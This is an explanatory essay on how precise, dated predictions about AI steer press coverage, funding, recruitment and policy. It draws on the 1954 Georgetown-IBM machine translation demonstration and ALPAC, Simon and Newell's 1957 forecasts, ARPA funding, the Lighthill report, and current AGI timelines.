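# How Precise Dated Predictions Shape Attention and Resources in AI

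## How a prediction can move money and attention

For about as long as people have worked on artificial intelligence (AI), some of them have predicted when machines will match human abilities. Many gave a year or a number of years, while others gave a range of dates or odds. In recent years most of these forecasts have concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that does most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people, though forecasters define it differently. Forecasters call an estimate of the arrival date a timeline. Investors, students, reporters and governments have to make decisions long before anyone can check a timeline, and some of them decide with a date in mind. It is hard to determine how much the date influences them and how much they would have done anyway.

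### Dates, odds and confidence

A dated prediction states that a named event will happen in or by a stated year, or within a stated number of years. A hedged estimate gives a range, a probability or a spread of dates. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich, of Air Street Capital, ended the nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Four months earlier LEAP, a panel of experts and proven forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had put its median year for AGI at 2050. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich did not define AGI. The LEAP panel took it to mean AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The 23 years between the two dates therefore reflect both a disagreement about the future and a disagreement about what AGI means, in unknown proportions.

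A forecast's precision is how narrowly it specifies the event, the date or the odds, which is separate from how confident the forecaster is that the event will happen. "A 20% chance by 2030" is precise, even though the forecaster thinks the event probably won't happen by then. "Machines will certainly outthink us one day" expresses complete confidence but specifies almost nothing. People can easily confuse precision with confidence, because an exact figure sounds carefully worked out however strongly the forecaster believes the event will happen.

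In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine and argue with. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario, which is a concrete, dated story of one possible future. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, that a "20 percent chance" gives a decisionmaker little information about whether any particular course of action would change the odds.

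### The likeliest year and the median year

A forecast spread over several years has more than one "date" in it. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 13% | 28% |
| 2029 | 11% | 39% |
| 2030 | 9% | 48% |
| 2031 | 7% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

The modal year is the single most likely one, here 2027. The median year is the one by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The cumulative probability is 48% at the end of 2030 and passes 50% during 2031, so the median is 2031. The forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still bet heavily against it, because 85% of the probability lies elsewhere. The forecast has no average date, because "never" can't be averaged with years.

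The median can also move over time while the mode stays the same. If new evidence shifts six percentage points from 2029, 2030 and 2031 to "later or never", the mode stays at 2027, but the total by the end of 2031 drops to 49% and the median moves past that date. Similarly, the median of *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from 2027 to 2028 shortly before publication in April 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, while the writers still regarded 2027 as close to the modal year. Much of the press then missed this distinction.

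### Four channels

A prediction can reach the world through press coverage, funding, recruitment and policy. A date does a slightly different job in each.

Reporters need a headline and a reason to run a story this week. A dated prediction gives them both, and a second story when the year arrives. The forecast in the table takes a paragraph to explain, so reporters are most likely to print its most striking figure, 2027, and leave out the 85%. This kind of simplification predates coverage of AGI. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe how scientific institutions and journalists present new findings as a "breakthrough", a single moment, and so misrepresent the long and uncertain work behind them.

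A dated prediction can move money by giving investors a deadline. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) writes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that hype creates the illusion of a rapidly closing window of opportunity, which causes a fear of missing out. An investor who believes that the market will belong to whoever leads it in 2027 cannot spend 2027 gathering evidence, whereas one who expects the same event in 2050 loses little by waiting a year. A near date therefore shifts investors' attention from whether the bet is good to whether they can risk being late.

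Belsunces Gonçalves's main argument, however, is that vague promises may hold money and attention for longer than promises that come due. Promises about AGI stretch into an undefined future, which makes them nearly impossible to check, a vagueness the paper calls "deep hype". Technologies with a narrow purpose recover less easily after a disappointment. On this view, a date makes a promise more urgent but shortens the time it can hold support. The argument is plausible but remains a conjecture, because it is based on a reading of public statements by AGI's promoters and does not compare the sums that dated and undated promises raised.

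A predicted date for AGI can affect recruitment by changing how people plan their careers. A student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job at an AI company will see the choice differently if they expect AGI in three years, because they would finish the thesis after it arrived. Predictions can also affect personal finances. In February 2024, Kokotajlo wrote, "I expect to need the money sometime in the next 3 years," because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% around then. He believed his own forecast, so his example doesn't show whether other people would change their plans because of it.

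Officials can use a predicted date to judge whether a policy would take effect in time. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, Sarma and colleagues warn, governments would have to radically shorten their preparations. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that promoters have used the nearness of AGI to argue for swift investment and light regulation, while the RAND team sees it as a reason to prepare sooner. Partly because the same date can support either response, the RAND team recommends that agencies tie their plans to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks unaided, and review their assumptions when those events occur.

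None of these channels is sealed off from the others. A large investment is itself news, and news brings applicants and questions from legislators.

### The sociology of expectations

Scholars were studying the effects of technological promises well before AGI became a commercial goal. Their field, the sociology of expectations, examines how statements about a technology's future steer money, people and legitimacy in the present. *Promising technology*, Van Lente's doctoral thesis (1993) and an early landmark in the field, follows promises at three levels: a research project at the Dutch company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Van Lente's central claim is that people convert promises into requirements. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. For example, if researchers tell their managers that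 a material will do a certain job and the managers plan around it, the researchers are then expected to deliver that material. If the promise names a year, they are also expected to deliver it by then.

The field soon gained an organisation, the Expectations Network, which was founded in 2002 according to its *About the network*. One of the network's starting observations was that early hype about new fields is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the subject to a wider readership in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Drawing on that editorial and later work, Konrad and Böhle report in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes* that promises have moved researchers, companies and policymakers into nanotechnology, graphene and synthetic biology. They list what shared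 visions of the future do for the people who hold them: mobilise, legitimise, guide and coordinate. Legitimacy matters as well as money, because a ministry that funds a speculative field has to justify the choice and can do so by citing a widely held expectation.

Brown and Michael describe the change of method as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. The analyst asks who is using a promise, and for what, instead of whether it will come true. They also caution that a representation of the future is different from its effects, which enthusiasts for the approach can forget. A promise may meet materials that are hard to work with or a public that is unimpressed. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (2012) distinguishes formal foresight, with its methods and commissioned studies, from the informal expectations that circulate everywhere else. A panel's median is formal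 foresight, while a chief executive's remark that AGI is three years away is an informal expectation and may well spread further.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Reflexivity is the way a forecast changes the behaviour of the people whose actions decide whether it comes true. A forecast about a technology can have some influence on the outcome because people build the technology, whereas a weather forecast can't affect the rain. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts draw funding and talent and signal urgency to regulators, which may speed development, while pessimistic ones may cut investment or induce complacency, which may slow it.

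One example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who made it, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep pace. The industry's trade association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and chipmakers, investors and governments could plan around the same dates.

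The chipmaking example is strong, but it may overstate how well predictions in general help bring about what they predict. Chipmakers knew fairly well what the next step required and could divide the work among themselves. Nobody has such a plan for AGI, so a date can bring in more money and people without any assurance that they will be enough. Reflexivity can also work against a forecast. A warning that frightens a government into restrictions may delay the event it foretold, and the forecaster will then look wrong because the warning worked. The RAND team mentions regulatory reactions that alter the path in unintended ways, but does not measure how much any AGI forecast has sped up or slowed down its own fulfilment.

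### Evidence of influence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a prediction changed anything, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The most direct evidence is testimony from people who acted, such as an investor who says a particular essay led them to start a fund, or a researcher who says a forecast led them to change jobs. Moore's remark is an example. Only the people involved know their reasons, but they may misremember them or prefer a flattering version.

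The next-best evidence is documents that cite the prediction, such as a grant proposal, a committee report or an industry roadmap, which have the advantage of being written at the time. A citation proves that somebody knew of the prediction and found it useful, but not that it decided the matter, because officials also collect quotations for choices they have already made. The text of the prediction is weaker evidence still. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two essays by heads of AI companies and notes that this method cannot establish how audiences received them.

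Popular histories mostly infer a prediction's influence from timing, noting that funding rose or fell after it came out. Delays make this evidence unreliable. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) relays computer scientist James Hendler's account of the "AI winter", the collapse in AI research funding in the 1980s. Hendler traces it partly to cuts that the United States government made in the 1970s, whose effects took five to ten years to appear because approved projects ran their course. Anyone looking only at the 1980s could miss those cuts and blame whichever prediction had failed most recently.

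Only experiments can isolate the effect of a prediction's wording, so they can test whether confident wording itself persuades people in a way that testimony and documents cannot. A researcher randomly gives people either a confident date or a hedged estimate for the same event, then compares what they believe or choose. Laboratory studies of confident and hedged advice disagree about how much confidence persuades people, and their participants are seldom ministers or fund managers making billion-dollar investments.

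### Rival explanations

Even when action clearly follows a prediction, something else, such as real technical progress, may account for both. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months because new models had done better on long programming tasks than the team expected. (The milestone is the point at which an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.) An investor who saw the same results and bought shares that spring would seem to be following the forecast, even though the investor and the forecasters had both responded to the same models.

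A prediction's influence also depends on who makes it. Barkett remarks that a claim about the future of AI carries no weight from an anonymous blogger, but becomes part of a shared vision when it comes from the head of the company building the system. If so, some of the effect credited to a date comes from the position of the person who gave it. Separating the two effects would require comparing the same speaker with and without a date, or the same date from speakers of different rank, and such cases are rare.

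People remember striking failures, and some websites collect them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what its makers call "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had marked four of the five settled ones as missed, including the claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups against 18 months of progress. Professional-grade forecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, by a little. Both records can be right, because the loudest predictions aren't representative. A list fixed in advance gives a fairer picture. The *State of AI Report* scored the ten predictions in its previous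 year's edition as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Such lists are rare. Most older predictions about AI were informal and had vague targets, and Sarma and colleagues note that nobody tracked them systematically.

Memory distorts our picture of how influential predictions were, as well as how accurate they were. Brown and Michael observe that people tend to redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened, so an investor who did well may sincerely remember a hunch as a conviction. Histories of AI also mostly record the dated predictions that came just before a boom or a collapse. Many equally precise and confident predictions influenced nobody, so hardly anyone remembers them now.

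## Machine translation: "five, perhaps three" years, 1954 to 1966

In January 1954, Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University in Washington, predicted that electronic translation might well be working in important fields in "five, perhaps three" years. Histories of machine translation, the use of computers to turn text in one language into another, still cite his forecast. The US government went on to spend up to $20 million on the technology. In 1966 a committee of experts advised that useful results were not in sight, and the government largely stopped funding it. The records of who paid, and when, do not fit well with the idea that the predicted date attracted the money and that missing the date lost it.

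### Two hundred and fifty words and six rules

Dostert had been General Eisenhower's interpreter during the Second World War and had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), he went to the first conference on machine translation in June 1952 as a sceptic and came back determined to prove the idea with a practical experiment. He took it to a friend, Thomas J. Watson, the founder of International Business Machines (IBM), who agreed to collaborate.

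Paul Garvin, another Georgetown linguist, did the linguistic work, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed it for the company's 701 computer. The dictionary held 250 Russian word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. The program used six rules to choose between the equivalents or change the word order. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can belong to the Russian word for "coal" or the word for "angle". A code number on the stem made the program check the next entry, and it printed "angle" if that was the ending *-a* or "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule reversed two neighbouring words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general".

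On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed English translations within seconds. Most of the sixty or so sentences, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes," followed a few patterns from organic chemistry. The rest covered subjects like politics, law and military affairs, and included "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

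Dostert and Garvin had selected these sentences in advance. None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Hutchins concludes that a bigger dictionary would have let the program translate more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But the general sentences depended on dictionary entries Garvin had written specially for them, so nobody could have extended the program to ordinary Russian.

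### How the newspapers reported it

The forecast came from IBM's (1954) press release for the occasion. In it, Dostert said the experiment had established that electronic translation was feasible, and that in three to five years it might well be "an accomplished fact" in important areas of several languages. Only the time frame was precise, because nobody had defined the important areas and Dostert hedged the forecast with "may well". In the same release he warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. He also called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights.

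Other forecasts made that day used the same range. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), in the *New York Times*, reported that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a special translating machine to be ready in three to five years. Ubell (1954), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported Dostert's estimate of "possibly three to five years" for machines that could read printed text without punched cards.

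Reporters were open about how small the experiment was. Plumb gave the 250-word vocabulary in the second paragraph of a front-page story, but immediately added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. In the *Christian Science Monitor*, Kenny (1954) printed the forecast together with the warning about the Russian book. The Jamestown Post-Journal (1954), a local paper in New York State, repeated IBM's text almost word for word, including the caveat. Chemical and Engineering News' *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954) called the work "an enormous step" but said it was still at an experimental stage. Headlines had less room for caveats. One from Toronto's *Globe and Mail*, listed in *Georgetown-IBM experiment*, was "Electronic translations possible in five years".

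The coverage misled readers about the system's limit. A vocabulary of 250 words sounds like a shortage that more punched cards would fix, but the real obstacle was the rules. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, notes that reporters preferred the general-interest sentences, which depended on specially written entries. Very few reporters repeated IBM's remark that even this small sample of two languages had needed two and a half times as many instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight.

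### Who paid, and from when

According to Hutchins, Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract funds for research at Georgetown. For more than two years he got very little. In *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (1957), Dostert recalled that work continued "on a very limited scale" until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) made a substantial grant. The money came largely from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director, Allen Dulles, was a good friend of Dostert's. It paid for a team of more than twenty researchers.

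The Soviet Union had moved sooner. Dimitrij Panov, the director of a Soviet institute for scientific information, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the program at work. His survey of the prospects for machine translation that October prompted the KGB, the Soviet security service, to support research. By early 1956 Soviet researchers had their own program, which translated English into Russian using 952 English words and simple rules that chose between equivalents by checking neighbouring words. Dostert reported that the researchers had acknowledged the connection with his experiment. The demonstration therefore helped prompt the Soviet work, but it came at a good moment. The authorities had lifted earlier prohibitions on such research after Stalin's death in 1953, and Soviet engineers were finishing a large computer, the BESM, on which to try machine translation.

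Dostert described the Soviet announcement as "not unrelated to" the renewal of American interest and support, and his grant arrived within months. The demonstration thus brought Georgetown its money partly through the Soviet response to it.

The best accounts of the spending are in an appendix to *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed the field.

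| Agency | Earliest entry | Total to 1965 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force | Fiscal year 1956 | $9.6 million |
| National Science Foundation | October 1954 | $6.6 million |
| Army | Fiscal years 1958–59 | $1.3 million |
| CIA, paid directly | June 1958 | $1.3 million |
| Navy | Single entry for 1953–60 | $1.0 million |
| All agencies | | $19.8 million |

These figures probably overstate American spending on machine translation research, which Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts nearer $12–13 million. He points out that the figures include conferences, the committee's own costs, linguistic research with little connection to translation and, he believes, a good deal of computer equipment.

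Agencies kept funding machine translation as Dostert's two predicted dates passed. The first was January 1957, and that year he told a conference that researchers were "still barely past the threshold of our investigation". The second was January 1959. The Air Force spent $1.5 million in fiscal year 1959, nearly four times as much as in 1956, and the NSF awarded more than three-quarters of its total in 1960 or later. If the missed dates had destroyed the agencies' confidence, their spending should have fallen sharply at the end of the 1950s.

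### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the director of the NSF, also acting for the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. The committee, known as ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

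The committee first considered whether the government needed more translation and decided that it did not. About 500 translators registered with the US Employment Service in Washington were looking for work, and the service had no requests for a full-time translator. The roughly $20 million spent on machine translation research in ten years was also more than the government spent on translation in one year, about $13 million.

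It then compared costs. The Air Force's translation service spent about $36 per 1,000 Russian words on machine translation corrected by people, a step called postediting, compared with $40 for its own human translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. It guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's machine system.

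ALPAC cited a study of translation quality in which people read different English versions of the same Russian documents. In physics, readers of raw machine output scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations and took 21% longer. Postediting narrowed the gaps to 13% and 11%. In another test, of the 22 translators whose verdicts Hutchins counts, eight found postediting harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. He criticises the committee for stressing the negative side of this result in the main report.

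ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It defined machine translation strictly, as translation that no human had edited. The committee still recommended support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right, and for tools to help human translators. Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics.

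Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and left the public and other scientists believing that the field had failed, but he warns against exaggerating its effect. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, Georgetown had received no money after 1963, and Harvard's work had stopped in 1964. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report came out, said that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. The Air Force's accounts partly support this, showing a fall to about $0.6 million in 1962 but a rise to $2.0 million in 1964. Funding seems to have been declining unevenly before ALPAC made the cuts a settled policy.

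### The date, the demonstration and the Cold War

Some officials were ready to fund machine translation before Dostert gave a date. At the 1952 conference, Duncan Harkin of the Department of Defense said he expected his department, and probably other agencies, to fund projects. The government was already worried about how little it knew of what the Soviet Union was doing, which is why Dostert chose to translate from Russian. This demand would have existed without any forecast, and explains why the military and the CIA supplied so much of the money.

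The demonstration then gave those officials a result to cite. Documents show its influence but not that of the predicted date. Soviet journals explained its six rules in 1955. ALPAC printed eleven of its sentences after the garbled output of four recent systems, remarked that the older samples were more readable, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins considers the comparison unfair, because Dostert and Garvin had built the 1954 program as a showcase for a few chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate ordinary scientific prose. Fair or not, the committee used the demonstration as evidence against the field. It did not mention the missed date in its chapter on the state of machine translation, and its arguments about cost, quality and need would have been just as strong if Dostert had never given one.

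The date may still have hurried officials even if the records don't show it. But the forecast and the demonstration reached the public in the same press release, so nobody can isolate the date's effect by comparing officials who knew of the forecast with officials who knew only of the demonstration. Hutchins cites no official saying that the date influenced a grant.

Hutchins has changed the emphasis of his own account. Hutchins (1994), in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, argues that newspaper reports that working systems were three to five years away led to disappointment when the systems did not appear, and eventually to ALPAC. His later accounts put more weight on the demonstration itself, whose fluent output made good automatic translation seem much closer than it was. As a result, he argues, agencies funded research more liberally and less critically than they should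 have, and the results were bound to disappoint them. He also credits the demonstration with making machine translation seem worth funding at all.

The later version fits the accounts better, since spending did not collapse when Dostert's dates passed.

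## Simon, Newell and the ten-year forecasts, 1957 to 1974

While the US government was still paying for machine translation, some of the founders of AI predicted when a much larger goal would be reached. The best-known forecasts came from Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and Allen Newell, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation. There is little evidence that promises like theirs won the field its funding and mixed evidence that breaking them lost it, though popular histories often make both claims.

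### Four predictions at a banquet

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to decisions in business and the armed forces. Simon and Newell describe the content of the talk as their joint product in the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

Simon told the audience that computers had so far solved well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and for which they know a workable method. Most of an executive's problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, are different. People solve those with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and Simon said that researchers were learning to program computers to do the same. His main example was a program that he, Newell and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw had written to find proofs in mathematical logic. He admitted that successful examples were "still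 very few". He then made four predictions, which the blog Conversable Economist reprints. Within ten years:

1. a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

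Only the first forecast, about chess, had clear resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened. The event took forty years to happen. IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him in 1997. According to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four.

Computers eventually proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians, but not by 1967. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for Britain's Science Research Council, still counted theorem proving among the field's disappointments. Whether the music prediction came true depended on which critics one asked. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and someone Simon considered a competent judge had told him the results were interesting. In psychology, Lighthill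 found that computer models had helped researchers discard unworkable theories, a much smaller change than Simon had predicted.

In an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Richard Bellman, a prominent mathematician, soon complained about the predictions to the journal that had printed them. Simon and Newell, in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They defended the predictions by saying, more openly than forecasters usually do, that they had given a date to attract attention. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, quotes them as wanting to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society to concern themselves" with developments that they expected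 within a decade.

Ptak (2011) reproduces part of a National Security Agency paper from about 1964 that calls the chess forecast "fatuous". Its author pointed out that a cyclist would also win the Olympic footraces if the rules allowed bicycles.

### Twenty years, a generation and "three to eight years"

Simon's most quoted forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date it to 1965, when he republished it in a book. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) checked this and other early forecasts against the original texts. He doubts that Simon meant machines with the full range of human abilities, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving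 equipment or serving customers face to face.

That is a weak reason for doubt, because under the principle of comparative advantage each party does the work at which it is relatively best, so people would still have jobs even if machines could do every job. Simon also made the technological claim and the economic claim in separate sentences. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. The forecast seems to have been about as bold as its reputation suggests.

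Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer about the date. In 1961 he thought machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. In 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

The mathematician I. J. Good hedged his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, provided that anyone built one in the next century. He put the odds of that at better than even. In 1970 he forecast a machine far more intelligent than any person for about 1994, give or take ten years. According to Muehlhauser, the most commonly quoted forecasts are Simon's twenty years and a far shorter one that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky, who may never have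 made it.

In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Darrach wrote that other researchers found this somewhat wishful and commonly asked for 15 years. Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal, according to histories that Muehlhauser consulted. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article was about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach said it could travel about the moon for months, but it could hardly manage a straight corridor. He also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

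Minsky later said he had agreed at the time with John McCarthy, another founder of AI, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years to build. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, or of McCarthy giving a similar one before 1977. Minsky's memory of his own caution may therefore be no more reliable than Darrach's quotation of him.

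### Why ARPA paid

In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the US Department of Defense founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which became the main funder of AI. Garvey argues that the 1957 predictions led the agency to pay close attention to AI, and then to fund Simon, Newell and others at unprecedented levels. The timing fits this argument, and Simon's audience had close ties to the military. But Garvey quotes no ARPA official who mentioned the forecasts, and the ARPA office that paid for most of this work did not open until 1962.

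The military was funding AI research before Simon made any dated predictions. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, the Air Force paid for nearly all of the work on Simon and Newell's theorem prover, which was running by 1956. Minsky and McCarthy started the AI project at MIT in September 1957, two months before the banquet. The director of a military-funded laboratory there verbally agreed to give them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

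ARPA made these projects much larger. At MIT it paid for Project MAC, a programme to let many people share one computer. Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded a laboratory. ARPA increased Stanford's funding in 1965, which paid for better computers and five large team projects. Carnegie grew more slowly, but Haigh notes that it had substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s.

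In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, the official who later began this spending, cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He argued that people and computers would have to work as partners until then, and allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". His case for funding therefore relied on full machine intelligence being some way off. In 1964 he justified ARPA's spending on AI by arguing that AI was a key to better military command-and-control systems.

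Personal trust seems to have mattered more to ARPA than any forecast. Haigh describes the agency as supporting well-connected groups without formal competitive review and without requiring specific results. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, and later returned there to run Project MAC. Newell recalled in 1984 that support on ARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings", so he and Simon probably did not aim their predictions at such a sponsor.

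Some researchers exaggerated to win grants. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, recalled that colleagues had promised ARPA too much, felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more. Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as head of MIT's AI laboratory, remembered a similar cycle when money was hard to get. Both were describing dealings with sponsors, which may have had little to do with the dates in speeches and magazines. The founding of the Stanford laboratory could connect the two. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded it with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If McCarthy told ARPA this, a date helped start a major laboratory, but Moravec's remark doesn't establish that he did.

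### Dreyfus and earlier doubters

ARPA's managers could have heard the opposite case at any point. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, that his picture of computing was static and almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the 1956 workshop where AI got its name, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines getting smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

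The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND report that he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly got quick results on simple problems, assumed that harder ones would need only more of the same, and then stalled. He thought this would continue because the programs worked through explicit rules and long lists of possibilities, while a person playing chess or reading a sentence notices what matters without checking everything else and uses context to cope with ambiguity. If he was right, success at simple tasks was no basis for a ten-year forecast about difficult ones.

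After reading the report, Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's arguments largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected them to be poor. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded, and often misrepresented Dreyfus when they did. Dreyfus's wording was partly to blame, because he often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer running the kinds of program then in use.

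The report did not slow funding, at least at first, since ARPA gave Stanford more money the year it came out. Many specialists were more cautious than Simon and Minsky. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

### The Lighthill report

British critics used the failed forecasts against AI. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the country's leading AI centre, at the University of Edinburgh, wanted to buy an American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, for an independent review. He spent 39 days on it, according to archival records cited in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

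Lighthill approved of work on automating particular tasks and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much harsher about research meant to join the two into a single science of intelligence, especially the building of general-purpose robots. He blamed much of the field's disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. For example, a program with 30 choices at every step must consider 810,000 sequences to look four steps ahead and about 656 billion to look eight ahead. Faster computers do little to offset such growth, so a program that handles a table-top puzzle may be useless in an ordinary room.

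Lighthill wrote of the "lamentable failure" of inflated predictions that went beyond what most researchers expected. In 1972, respected scientists were still suggesting in letters to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought the field perhaps deserved to be judged by its results rather than its early hopes, but he decided that some comparison with the old forecasts was fair because people were still making new ones. He made missed forecasts part of his argument, whereas ALPAC had assessed machine translation without mentioning Dostert's missed date.

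The failed predictions were not Lighthill's only reason, and perhaps not the main one. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If the council had largely made up its mind, the failed predictions gave it a respectable argument for its decision.

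The council published the review in 1973 as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues), with comments from four other researchers. An introduction to the online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. A leading AI textbook says that the government ended support at all but two universities. Research continued, but the next major national programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie on the sidelines. He was defending his own work, but his claim reflects the report's partial focus on Michie and the laboratory he ran.

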